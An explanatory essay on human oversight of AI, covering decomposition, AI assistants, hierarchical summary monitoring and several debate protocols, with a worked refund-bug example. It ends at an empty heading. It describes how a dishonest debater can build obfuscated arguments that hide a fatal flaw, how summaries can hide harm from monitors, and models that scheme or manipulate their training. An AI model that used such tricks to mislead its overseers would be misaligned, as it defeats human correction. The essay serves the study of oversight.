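# When a fix for one weakness of human oversight of AI worsens another

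## What human overseers find hard, and three remedies

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer judges whether an AI system's work is correct and safe, and can correct the work, reject it or stop the system. Overseers make mistakes, partly because AI systems now produce long and technical work faster than anyone can read it. Researchers and companies have responded with remedies, each a change to the review process that targets one weakness of the overseer. A remedy can correct that weakness but, as a side effect, make a different one worse.

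People check AI work both during training and after release. In training, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. A rating error therefore affects the model's later answers too. If raters regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the model learns to write fluent wrong answers. As Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity*, unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good.

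After release, the overseer checks particular pieces of work. Much of this work now comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or using websites. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the points at which a person can take part: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the actions as they happen, stepping in midway, inspecting the result or investigating an accident. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, but a person shown hundreds of commands may miss the one that matters. Governance frameworks tend to list what overseers must be able to do, but according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

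### Knowledge, reasoning depth and time

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the part of an online shop's software that pays refunds. The change covers three thousand lines in forty files, the automatic tests pass, and one engineer has to decide whether it goes live. It contains a serious error. The old code recorded each refund in the database before sending the money, but the new code sends the money first. In a file the agent did not touch, an old routine looks for approved refunds that have no record after thirty seconds and pays them again. When the database is slow, some customers get their money twice.

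The engineer may miss this for lack of knowledge. Whether the second payment goes through depends on whether the payment company discards duplicate requests, and someone who has never worked with that company's systems may not think to ask. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists machine code, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem as cases where people struggle to judge an outcome directly. In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests did not catch. Self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of these defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though both rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

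Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps an overseer must follow to reach one judgement. Understanding the double refund takes about five: the money leaves first, the record comes late, the old routine finds no record, it pays again, and the payment company accepts the second request. An engineer can know each of these facts and still not connect them, because they sit in different places and each looks harmless alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, noted that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to see, and that an objection pointing out the flaw may have a flaw of its own.

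The engineer also has other work waiting. As review volume (the number of separate items an overseer must judge) rises, each item tends to get less care. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that reviewers are worse at detecting defects in large code changes, and that under time pressure they inspect hastily or skip the review. AI-written code seems to add to the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' code changes get reviewed less often than people's do, although the gap has been shrinking.

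These weaknesses are connected because time can partly make up for missing knowledge and limited reasoning depth. With a free week, the engineer could read the payment company's manual and draw the chain of events on paper. Any remedy that uses up the overseer's time therefore leaves less of it to make up for the other weaknesses.

### Splitting the judgement

Decomposition means splitting one hard judgement into smaller ones and then combining the answers, a step called aggregation. It mainly addresses reasoning depth. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or understand well enough to judge. In their method, Iterated Amplification, a person answers a hard question by writing smaller ones, one at a time, and getting an answer to each from a copy of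 the current model. Training teaches the model to give the person's final answer directly, so it can handle harder subquestions in the next round.

One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The person choosing asks separately about usefulness, cost and risks. Cost is then divided into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the division continues until each question is one that somebody can answer. The person still has to weigh the answers against each other, which requires value judgements as well as facts.

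In the experiments behind the proposal, the model learned five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network, almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the tasks, and Christiano and colleagues stated that the results gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks. They also expected drawbacks. Solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem, and accuracy fell slightly with each added level, because one right answer at the top needs several right answers below. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) still describes decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, the field's name for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors.

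Decomposing the review of the refund change might give the engineer forty questions, one for each file, asking whether the new code does what its description promises. Each takes a few minutes and only a step or two of reasoning, but the engineer now has to make forty judgements instead of one and may be skimming by the thirtieth. None of the questions covers the old routine, because the agent never touched it, so the engineer can answer all forty correctly and still approve the double payment. Somebody would have to think of asking what else in the software relies on the order of payment and record. Leike and colleagues made the general point that a split must be exhaustive, because in training a model may develop in any direction on an aspect that nobody assesses.

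### Giving the overseer an AI assistant

AI assistance is evidence, criticism, explanation or a verdict that an AI system gives the overseer. It can supply missing knowledge, and some forms also shorten the reasoning the overseer must do. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, based a training scheme called recursive reward modeling on it. People first train a model on a task they can judge unaided, and that model then helps them judge a more capable one. For example, a reader assessing an AI-written fantasy novel might have assistants outline the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, all easier tasks than writing the novel.

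Leike and colleagues warned in the proposal that as the chain of models grows, the person relies on the assistants for more of the evaluation. They left open whether one assistant's mistake would lead to larger mistakes in the next model or whether the process could be made to correct itself.

Debate gives the overseer two assistants with opposed interests. In the version that Irving and colleagues described, two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one told the most useful truth, and that system wins. For example, when asked where a traveller should go on holiday, one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only this line of argument, rather than every possible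 argument, because each debater has a reason to attack the other's weakest point.

The design depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues thought experiments should test. They worried that judges might cling to their existing beliefs. They also described a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to a single inference, stated in terms the judge has never met. Recent evidence is encouraging for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing one expert argue for one answer brought no such gain.

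For the refund change, an assistant could look up how the payment company treats duplicates, read the forty files along with the rest of the software, and flag three possible problems. If the double payment is among them, the engineer can confirm it in minutes. If it is not, the engineer has probably spent the hour on the three flagged places, and the rest of the code now looks safer. Over-reliance means judging worse with assistance than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. An engineer who didn't know enough to check the code may not know enough to check the assistant either. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is ignoring the assistant when it is right, as the engineer might after a run of false alarms.

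### Replacing the record with a summary

A summary saves time by replacing a full account with a short one. Leike and colleagues had already listed summaries among the kinds of help an assistant could give, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tried the idea on whole novels. An OpenAI model summarised short stretches of a book, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. At the upper levels, the people who rated the model's output worked from the lower-level summaries and had not read the book. Having them read all of it would have cost more than fifty times as much per judgement.

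The finished summaries contained important events but often left out important details or missed the wider context. Wu and colleagues counted it as an advantage that a reader could trace a fact in a summary back through the lower levels to the original passage, but an overseer can't trace a detail that the summary leaves out.

Companies use the same technique to monitor AI systems at work. In February 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) described how Anthropic looked for misuse of a model that can operate a computer. A model condensed each interaction, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text), to a few hundred. A further summary then covered many interactions by one user, which can reveal harm that no single interaction shows, such as a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers through thousands of ordinary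 clicks. Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. In daily use, reviewers who agreed that a user's summary pointed to misuse then read the cited originals and a random sample of others. This check guards well against false accusations but is less effective against harm that the summary omitted, because the omission gives reviewers no reason to read the originals.

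With the refund change, the engineer might read a half-page summary that lists as the main improvement that customers no longer wait for the database before they get their money. Every sentence is true, but the summary omits the old routine, which the engineer could have found in the full software. The engineer saves time but knows less about the change.

### How to recognise a side effect

A remedy can also fail without making another weakness worse. If the forty questions about the refund code are as hard as the original one, the engineer gains nothing from the split. Identifying a side effect requires comparing what the overseer did with what the same overseer would have done unaided. If the engineer would probably have noticed the double payment when reading the whole change, but missed it after thirty small approvals, then the split caused the miss by raising the review volume. A remedy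 with such a side effect may still be worth using if it prevents more errors than it causes.

To make the comparison, researchers need tasks where they can find out the right answer but the overseer cannot. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then work with the model, and the experts only score the result at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified trial that used answer keys in place of experts. In one task, people answered specialist exam questions without having the knowledge they needed. In the other, they lacked time, with five minutes for questions about a story of some 5,000 words. With a chat assistant, their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%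 on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the stories, well above the model's accuracy alone. Only four people's results counted for each task, and unlike real overseers, they saw the correct answer after every question.

A rise in average accuracy can conceal a side effect. When the AI system is right, an overseer who agrees with it changes nothing, so the value of the check lies in the cases where the system is wrong. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for the items the model got right and those it got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) did so for 3,957 items, taking the most common answer of three raters on each. In one condition, the raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, with reasons. Their overall accuracy was 61.7% with this help and 62.5% without it, but on items that the model got wrong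 when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

The average hid this because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Raters gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items the model got right, which adds about 4.8 points to the total, and lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracts about 5.6. With a second form of help, in which a model split the task and filled in the parts it was confident about, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that the help caused the drop. The model's answer when working alone could also differ from the advice a rater saw.

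Time also matters to the comparison, because people who catch more errors with a remedy but take twice as long might have done as well with the extra time alone. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference may be time spent repairing the defect, so the figures do not show that slower reading would have caught the missed defects.

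Finally, a study should record how sure people are when they miss an error, because an overseer who feels no doubt will approve the work without asking for help. In that experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. A remedy can shift confidence and accuracy by different amounts. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, unaided people were on average 54% confident on the exam questions and 57% accurate, so they slightly underrated themselves. With the assistant they were 80% confident and 75% accurate, so they slightly overrated themselves. But on the timed stories, the assistant brought confidence and accuracy closer together, from 38% and 49% to 75% and 77%.

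## What theory says about splitting a judgement into parts

Decomposition reduces reasoning depth but increases review volume, which can grow very quickly. Suppose an overseer splits a claim into q subclaims, splits each of those into q more, and continues for d levels. The bottom level then has q^d claims that somebody has to judge directly. With ten subclaims per split, three levels produce 1,000 claims to judge, which would take one person 50 hours at three minutes each.

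### Depth, volume and small errors

Irving and colleagues described a way to split any long chain of reasoning. The person or system making the argument states what it has established by the halfway point, and the two halves become separate claims. Each half is then split the same way until every piece is a single step. An argument of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of halving. An overseer who reads all the single steps makes 1,024 judgements with a reasoning depth of one, instead of one judgement with a depth of 1,024.

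Combining the answers is easy in this example, because two correct halves make a correct whole. In most real tasks, somebody also has to confirm that the subclaims together support the claim above them. If each claim is split into ten, three levels deep, this requires 111 such checks (1 + 10 + 100) in addition to checking the 1,000 claims at the bottom.

More judgements also mean more mistakes. Suppose a piece of work is acceptable only if all of its 100 parts are right. Suppose also that the overseer judges each part correctly 99% of the time, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. The chance of judging all 100 correctly is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 parts it is about 1 in 23,000. To judge all 100 correctly nine times out of ten, the overseer would have to be right about each one 99.9% of the time.

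The overseer's mistakes here reduce precision much more than recall. If one part in 100 is wrong, the overseer flags that part 99% of the time, but also flags one sound part on average, so about half of the flags are false alarms. If all 100 parts are sound, the overseer raises at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

Repetition reduces these mistakes but requires more judgements. If three people judge each part independently and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong verdict on a part falls from 1% to about 0.03%. The chance of getting all 100 right rises to about 97%, but the number of judgements rises to 300. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies error correction to language models' own work. The method splits a task into the smallest possible steps, gives each step to a separate call to a model, and corrects errors at each step. Repetition doesn't protect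 against a mistake that every attempt shares, so the method also discards answers whose form suggests that such mistakes are more likely.

### Why a sample can miss a single flaw

An overseer who is short of time may judge only some of the parts. If only one of 100 parts is wrong, a random sample of ten includes it 10% of the time, and an overseer who wants a 90% chance of finding it has to read 90 parts. But if 20 of the 100 parts are wrong, a random sample of ten includes at least one about 90% of the time. Sampling therefore works much better when a wrong conclusion requires many wrong parts than when one is enough.

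Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, proved a formal version of this. They consider a single AI system that tries to convince an overseer that the result of a long computation is correct, when some of the steps rely on human judgement. They call the computation robust if its result would stay the same after a small fraction of the human answers changed. In one of their protocols, the number of answers the overseer has to check depends only on that fraction. If the result would stay the same with errors in 5% of the answers, the overseer has to check about the same number whether the computation uses a thousand human answers or a million.

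They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the overseer has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn does not mean much. They suggest that designers could make more tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this again adds judgements.

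Many important judgements are not robust. One old routine made the refund change unsafe, no matter how sound the forty rewritten files were. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost governments and companies millions of dollars. Reading a tenth of the sentences in such a document would not be enough to certify it.

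### Letting an opponent choose the part

Debate is meant to let a human judge find the one bad part of an argument without reading the rest. One AI system, usually called Alice in papers on debate, splits a claim into q subclaims and defends it. A second system, Bob, points to a supposedly false subclaim. Alice splits that subclaim, Bob chooses again, and after d choices the judge decides about a single end point. The judge has followed one path of d steps through a tree with q^d end points, so both depth and volume stay low.

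Irving and colleagues illustrated this by counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below about a million and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then gives a count for half of that half, and so on. After 20 halvings a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test instead of a million. If both systems had unlimited computing power, debate could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

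Debate could narrow a dispute about software in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate over a large code change. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value, and Alice traces through the function to defend it. Bob then disputes a single call to a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

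Debate may also give judges facts they lacked, but these savings depend on Bob choosing the right part. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half contains the miscount, and finding out may take as much work as the original count. If Bob can only choose parts at random, the chance of reaching a single false end point is 1 in q^d, the same as picking one end point at random. Chen and colleagues also say that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They doubt that this is realistic, so they designed protocols with only one system.

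### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate in which people played the debaters as well as the judge, mainly on physics problems. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, dishonest debaters had used ambiguous words and settled on a meaning later, so a new rule let opponents question them about what they meant. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that contained a fatal error without giving any clue to where it was. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

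The simplest example uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

1. Alice and Bob both run the quick test, so both know that the number has factors.
2. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. Alice divides the range where the smaller factor would have to lie into 100 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor.
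3. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Bob knows that one must be, but could identify it only by finding the factor.
4. Bob picks an interval. In 99 cases out of 100 the claim about it is true, every further claim Alice makes about that interval is also true, and Alice wins.
5. If Bob happens to pick the right interval, Alice divides it into 100 smaller ones, and Bob faces the same odds again. After three levels there are a million intervals, and only one of the claims about them is false.

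The judge cannot just side with Bob in such cases, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with a million steps, and Bob replies that it contains an error but cannot say where. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument, one system that vouches for it, and another that claims there is an error but cannot locate it. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the sound argument and almost certainly all correct in the unsound one.

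Barnes and Christiano conceded that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, since searching for factors is clearly harder than following a proof that the quick test works. But they also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. The debater then defends both claims in a similar way with new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and the structure doesn't show which.

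The debater looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. It should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

Honest arguments in these debates looked much the same, because explaining an expert's conclusion to someone without the expert's concepts also took many steps. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The debaters' widest disagreement about any end point was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an end point, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. An expert who senses that an opponent's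 argument is suspicious from having solved many similar problems may have no step-by-step case to put to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. Random checks would do this if the argument is small, or if it would stay correct unless it had many flaws. They expected the same limit to affect Iterated Amplification, where splitting a question may produce subquestions that the model cannot answer.

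### Writing out the whole argument

One answer to the problem is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. Alice has to write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step as wrong. The judge looks only at that step, and Alice wins if it is correct. Obfuscation fails because Bob never has to solve a problem that was too hard for Alice. He only has to predict how a person would judge each step.

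The human workload no longer grows with the length of the work. To train a model that drafts contracts, for instance, a rater would read a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract. Because people don't always answer consistently, another version of the protocol has Alice state how likely a person is to answer yes at each step. If Bob disputes the figure, the judge collects several human answers and compares them with Alice's figure.

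However, this protocol requires the complete argument to exist. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post, explains why this may be impractical. An AI system can reach an answer in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned from enormous amounts of data. Spelling out those shortcuts for a person might take a text as long as the training data. In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

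Expanding only the step Bob disputes saves effort but can bring back the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice's short version has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps, but if Bob picks one step and Alice explains only that one, the two texts total about 2,000 steps. However, Bob may be unable to tell whether a given shortcut produced the right answer, in which case Alice can include one false step among the 1,000.

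### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short version but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits the claim as before. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and claims that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that subclaim, and a human judges the last round. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she named the right direction.

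In the debate about the huge number, Bob can answer that exactly one of the 100 intervals contains a factor and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. Bob's estimate for Alice's original claim is then zero, which is correct. To earn a large reward, Alice would have to find the interval where Bob is wrong to be 99% sure there is no factor, and Alice cannot find it either. On any other interval, Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point, so Alice no longer gains much by hiding a flaw that neither system can find. If Alice repeats the split one level down, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a point.

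But Bob can use the same answer against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them. A dishonest Bob again asserts that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows that all of them are true, but she can correct each of these estimates by only one percentage point, even though Bob's estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong. The two debates look identical under the protocol, so Alice loses both.

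Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only when the argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being changed, the answer to the whole has at most a ρ times ε chance of changing, where ρ is a small number. An argument that needs all of its 100 parts has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each part can make the whole certainly wrong. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability for each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

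Losing a true but fragile argument is at least a safe failure. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the protocol to outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. They note that the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question rather than a false one, although it would be of little use if many of the relevant questions were unstable. Their outline also has to assume that human answers at the end points are reliable enough to reward the truth. Mathematical proofs do depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them by computer and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

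The protocol also has two technical drawbacks. Its guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions rather than for each one, which may be enough for training but is less reassuring for a single important decision. Bob also has to track every possible combination of answers to the q subclaims, which multiplies the computation by 2^(3q), or about a billion for ten subclaims. Alice therefore has to split each claim into only a few parts, so reaching the same number of end points takes more levels.

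### Testing how fragile a conclusion is

Li, Xun and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob works out how easily errors in those answers could overturn the conclusion. If it would be too easy, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches an end point, which a person judges.

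In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The judge would accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet this test. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching a lie is at least 17 in 66, slightly more than 1 in 4. Checking ten different papers at random raises that chance to at least 96%.

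Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If the true number is 49, she is lying about only one paper, and Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it by checking one at random. He would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the rules, Alice loses for making such a claim, even if it is true. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people should distrust any argument that relies on many imprecise human judgements and would fail if a single one were wrong.

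Bob's first check uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity, and ρ is its upper limit in this protocol. To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of changed answers that would reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. If Alice claims 66 papers, reversing the majority takes 17 changes, so a weight of 1/17 for each paper is enough, and the total is about 3.9. Li and colleagues work with exact thirds and get 4. If Alice claims 50 papers, a single change reverses the majority, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

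Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all the false answers would reverse it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. Over d levels, his chance of picking a false one every time is at least 1 in ρ^d. The table compares three kinds of claim, assuming that Alice makes the same kind at each of three levels.

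| Claim at each level | Fewest false subclaims that can hide a false conclusion | Chance that one pick finds a false subclaim | Chance of reaching a false end point after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, a majority is needed | 17 | about 1 in 4 | 1 in 4^3, or 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 are true, a majority is needed | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50^3, or 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, all are needed | 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 99^3, or 1 in 970,299 |

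The full tree has 99^3, or 970,299, end points in each case. With a sensitivity of 4, about 190 runs of the debate, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same tree, but the two systems would have to work through every end point. The number of runs is far smaller than the number of end points, but it still grows exponentially with the number of levels, and at ten levels 4^10 is more than a million.

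This protocol covers the same class of questions as prover-estimator debate, so fragile but true arguments still lose. Its advantage is that the guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, without needing an opinion about which are true. However, everyone has to agree in advance on the rule for combining the answers, and a person has to be able to confirm that Alice's subclaims fit the rule.

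Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the number of checks needed to tell a true conclusion from a false one is at least proportional to ρ^d. For three levels and a sensitivity of 4, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 checks, counting both Bob's and the judge's. An honest Bob who helps the judge cannot lower that number.

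The proof treats human judgement as a black box, meaning the systems can ask a person questions and receive answers but cannot use any knowledge of how the person reaches them. Far fewer checks can be enough when the source of answers has a known structure. Chen and colleagues describe a protocol that needs only one query if the answers follow a certain kind of simple formula, as answers from a suitably encoded database would. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could open up human judgement the way classical proof methods open up a computer program, but they do not settle whether some weaker assumption about it would help.

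### When the parts share an assumption

All of these protocols assume that correct answers to the parts lead to the correct answer for the whole. A bad split can make this assumption false, as in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where a model's subtasks left out the question of whether an assistant was being deceptive. Even with a good split, judging the parts may not be enough. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) studies systems that learn both a high-level plan and the low-level actions to carry it out, and assumes that people can judge only outputs below a certain size. Low-level feedback was enough when people could give numerical scores, but the system also needed high-level comparisons when people could say only which of two outputs was better.

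Combining the parts is especially difficult when they are uncertain and their errors are correlated. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of agents is safe. In its example, ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, together they show that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same theory of how such models behave, and if that theory is wrong, they are all misleading.

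An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before the studies, that the model is scheming. A harmless model passes every study, and a scheming model passes each one half the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten studies. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times as high. Each paper may have reported its own result correctly, and the error arises only when somebody combines the results.

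Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to three sources. AI agents share training data and internal parameters, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others appear only across three or more papers. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out become wrong at the same time.

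Sampling does not solve this problem. If Bob picks one of the ten papers for a person to examine, it may well pass, because that person may accept the shared theory too. The mistake is in the rule for combining the papers, which everyone accepted at the start. Asking several reviewers has the same weakness if they share a bias. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols, which mostly combine the parts by simple logic, are not suitable for overall safety assessments. They still expect decomposition to be useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, though experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model.

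Reviewers of a real safety case ran into this difficulty. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming. For each claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the evidence moderately supported the claims that the models had limited stealth and limited awareness of their own situation. But the probabilities were highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence were not independent. The two reviewers who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the resulting figures were not directly useful.

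Bowkis and colleagues suggest that techniques from forecasting and safety engineering may help, such as diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Fewer pieces would also be easier to combine, and an AI agent could pick out the most important papers from a large collection. But the reviewers would then have to trust the agent's selection.

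## What theory says about assistants and summaries

An overseer who lets an AI agent pick out the important papers has less to read but relies more on the agent. Whether this improves oversight depends on how often the agent is right and on what the overseer does when it is wrong.

### When help turns to harm

Suppose an assistant is right on a fraction a of the items. It raises the overseer's accuracy by g percentage points on those items and lowers it by l points on the rest. The net change in overall accuracy is a·g − (1 − a)·l, which is zero when a = l/(g + l). Below that value, the assistant lowers the overseer's overall accuracy.

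As an illustration, an overseer might gain g = 15 points on items where the assistant is right and lose l = 20 points where it is wrong. If the assistant is right on 90% of the items, the overseer gains 13.5 points and loses 2 overall, for a net gain of 11.5. If it is right on only half, the overseer gains 7.5 points and loses 10, for a net loss of 2.5. The overseer breaks even when the assistant is right on about 57% of the items.

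Most workloads mix easy and hard items. If 80% of the items are easy and 20% are hard, help raises average accuracy by 8.7 points, even though the overseer does worse on the hard items than without it. The help may still be worthwhile, because in this example the losses would outweigh the gains only if a mistake on a hard item did more than 18 times as much harm as a mistake on an easy one. With the gains and losses that Shi and colleagues measured, a model would have to get about 69% of items right to break even, slightly more than the 65.3% that their model got right.

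A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows where g and l come from. It assumes that people keep their own answer when the advice agrees with it. Advice then helps only when it moves someone from a wrong answer to the right one, and harms only when it does the reverse. The illustrative figures fit an overseer who is right 60% of the time without advice and accepts three in eight correct objections and one in three mistaken ones.

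Encouraging this overseer to trust the assistant more would raise both g and l, and warning them about it would lower both. An overseer who is equally likely to accept good and bad objections gains from the assistant only if it is more accurate than they are, which here means above 60%. One who accepts 60% of the good objections and 20% of the bad ones gains if the assistant is right more than a third of the time. Telling good advice from bad therefore matters more than how much the overseer trusts the assistant overall.

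Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Their estimates imply that the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong, a net gain of roughly 3 points. They also simulated having a person and the AI judge separately, with a second person settling any disagreement. This was on average 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

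But on the items the AI got wrong, this arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people who had never seen that answer often made the same mistake.

### Errors that the assistant shares

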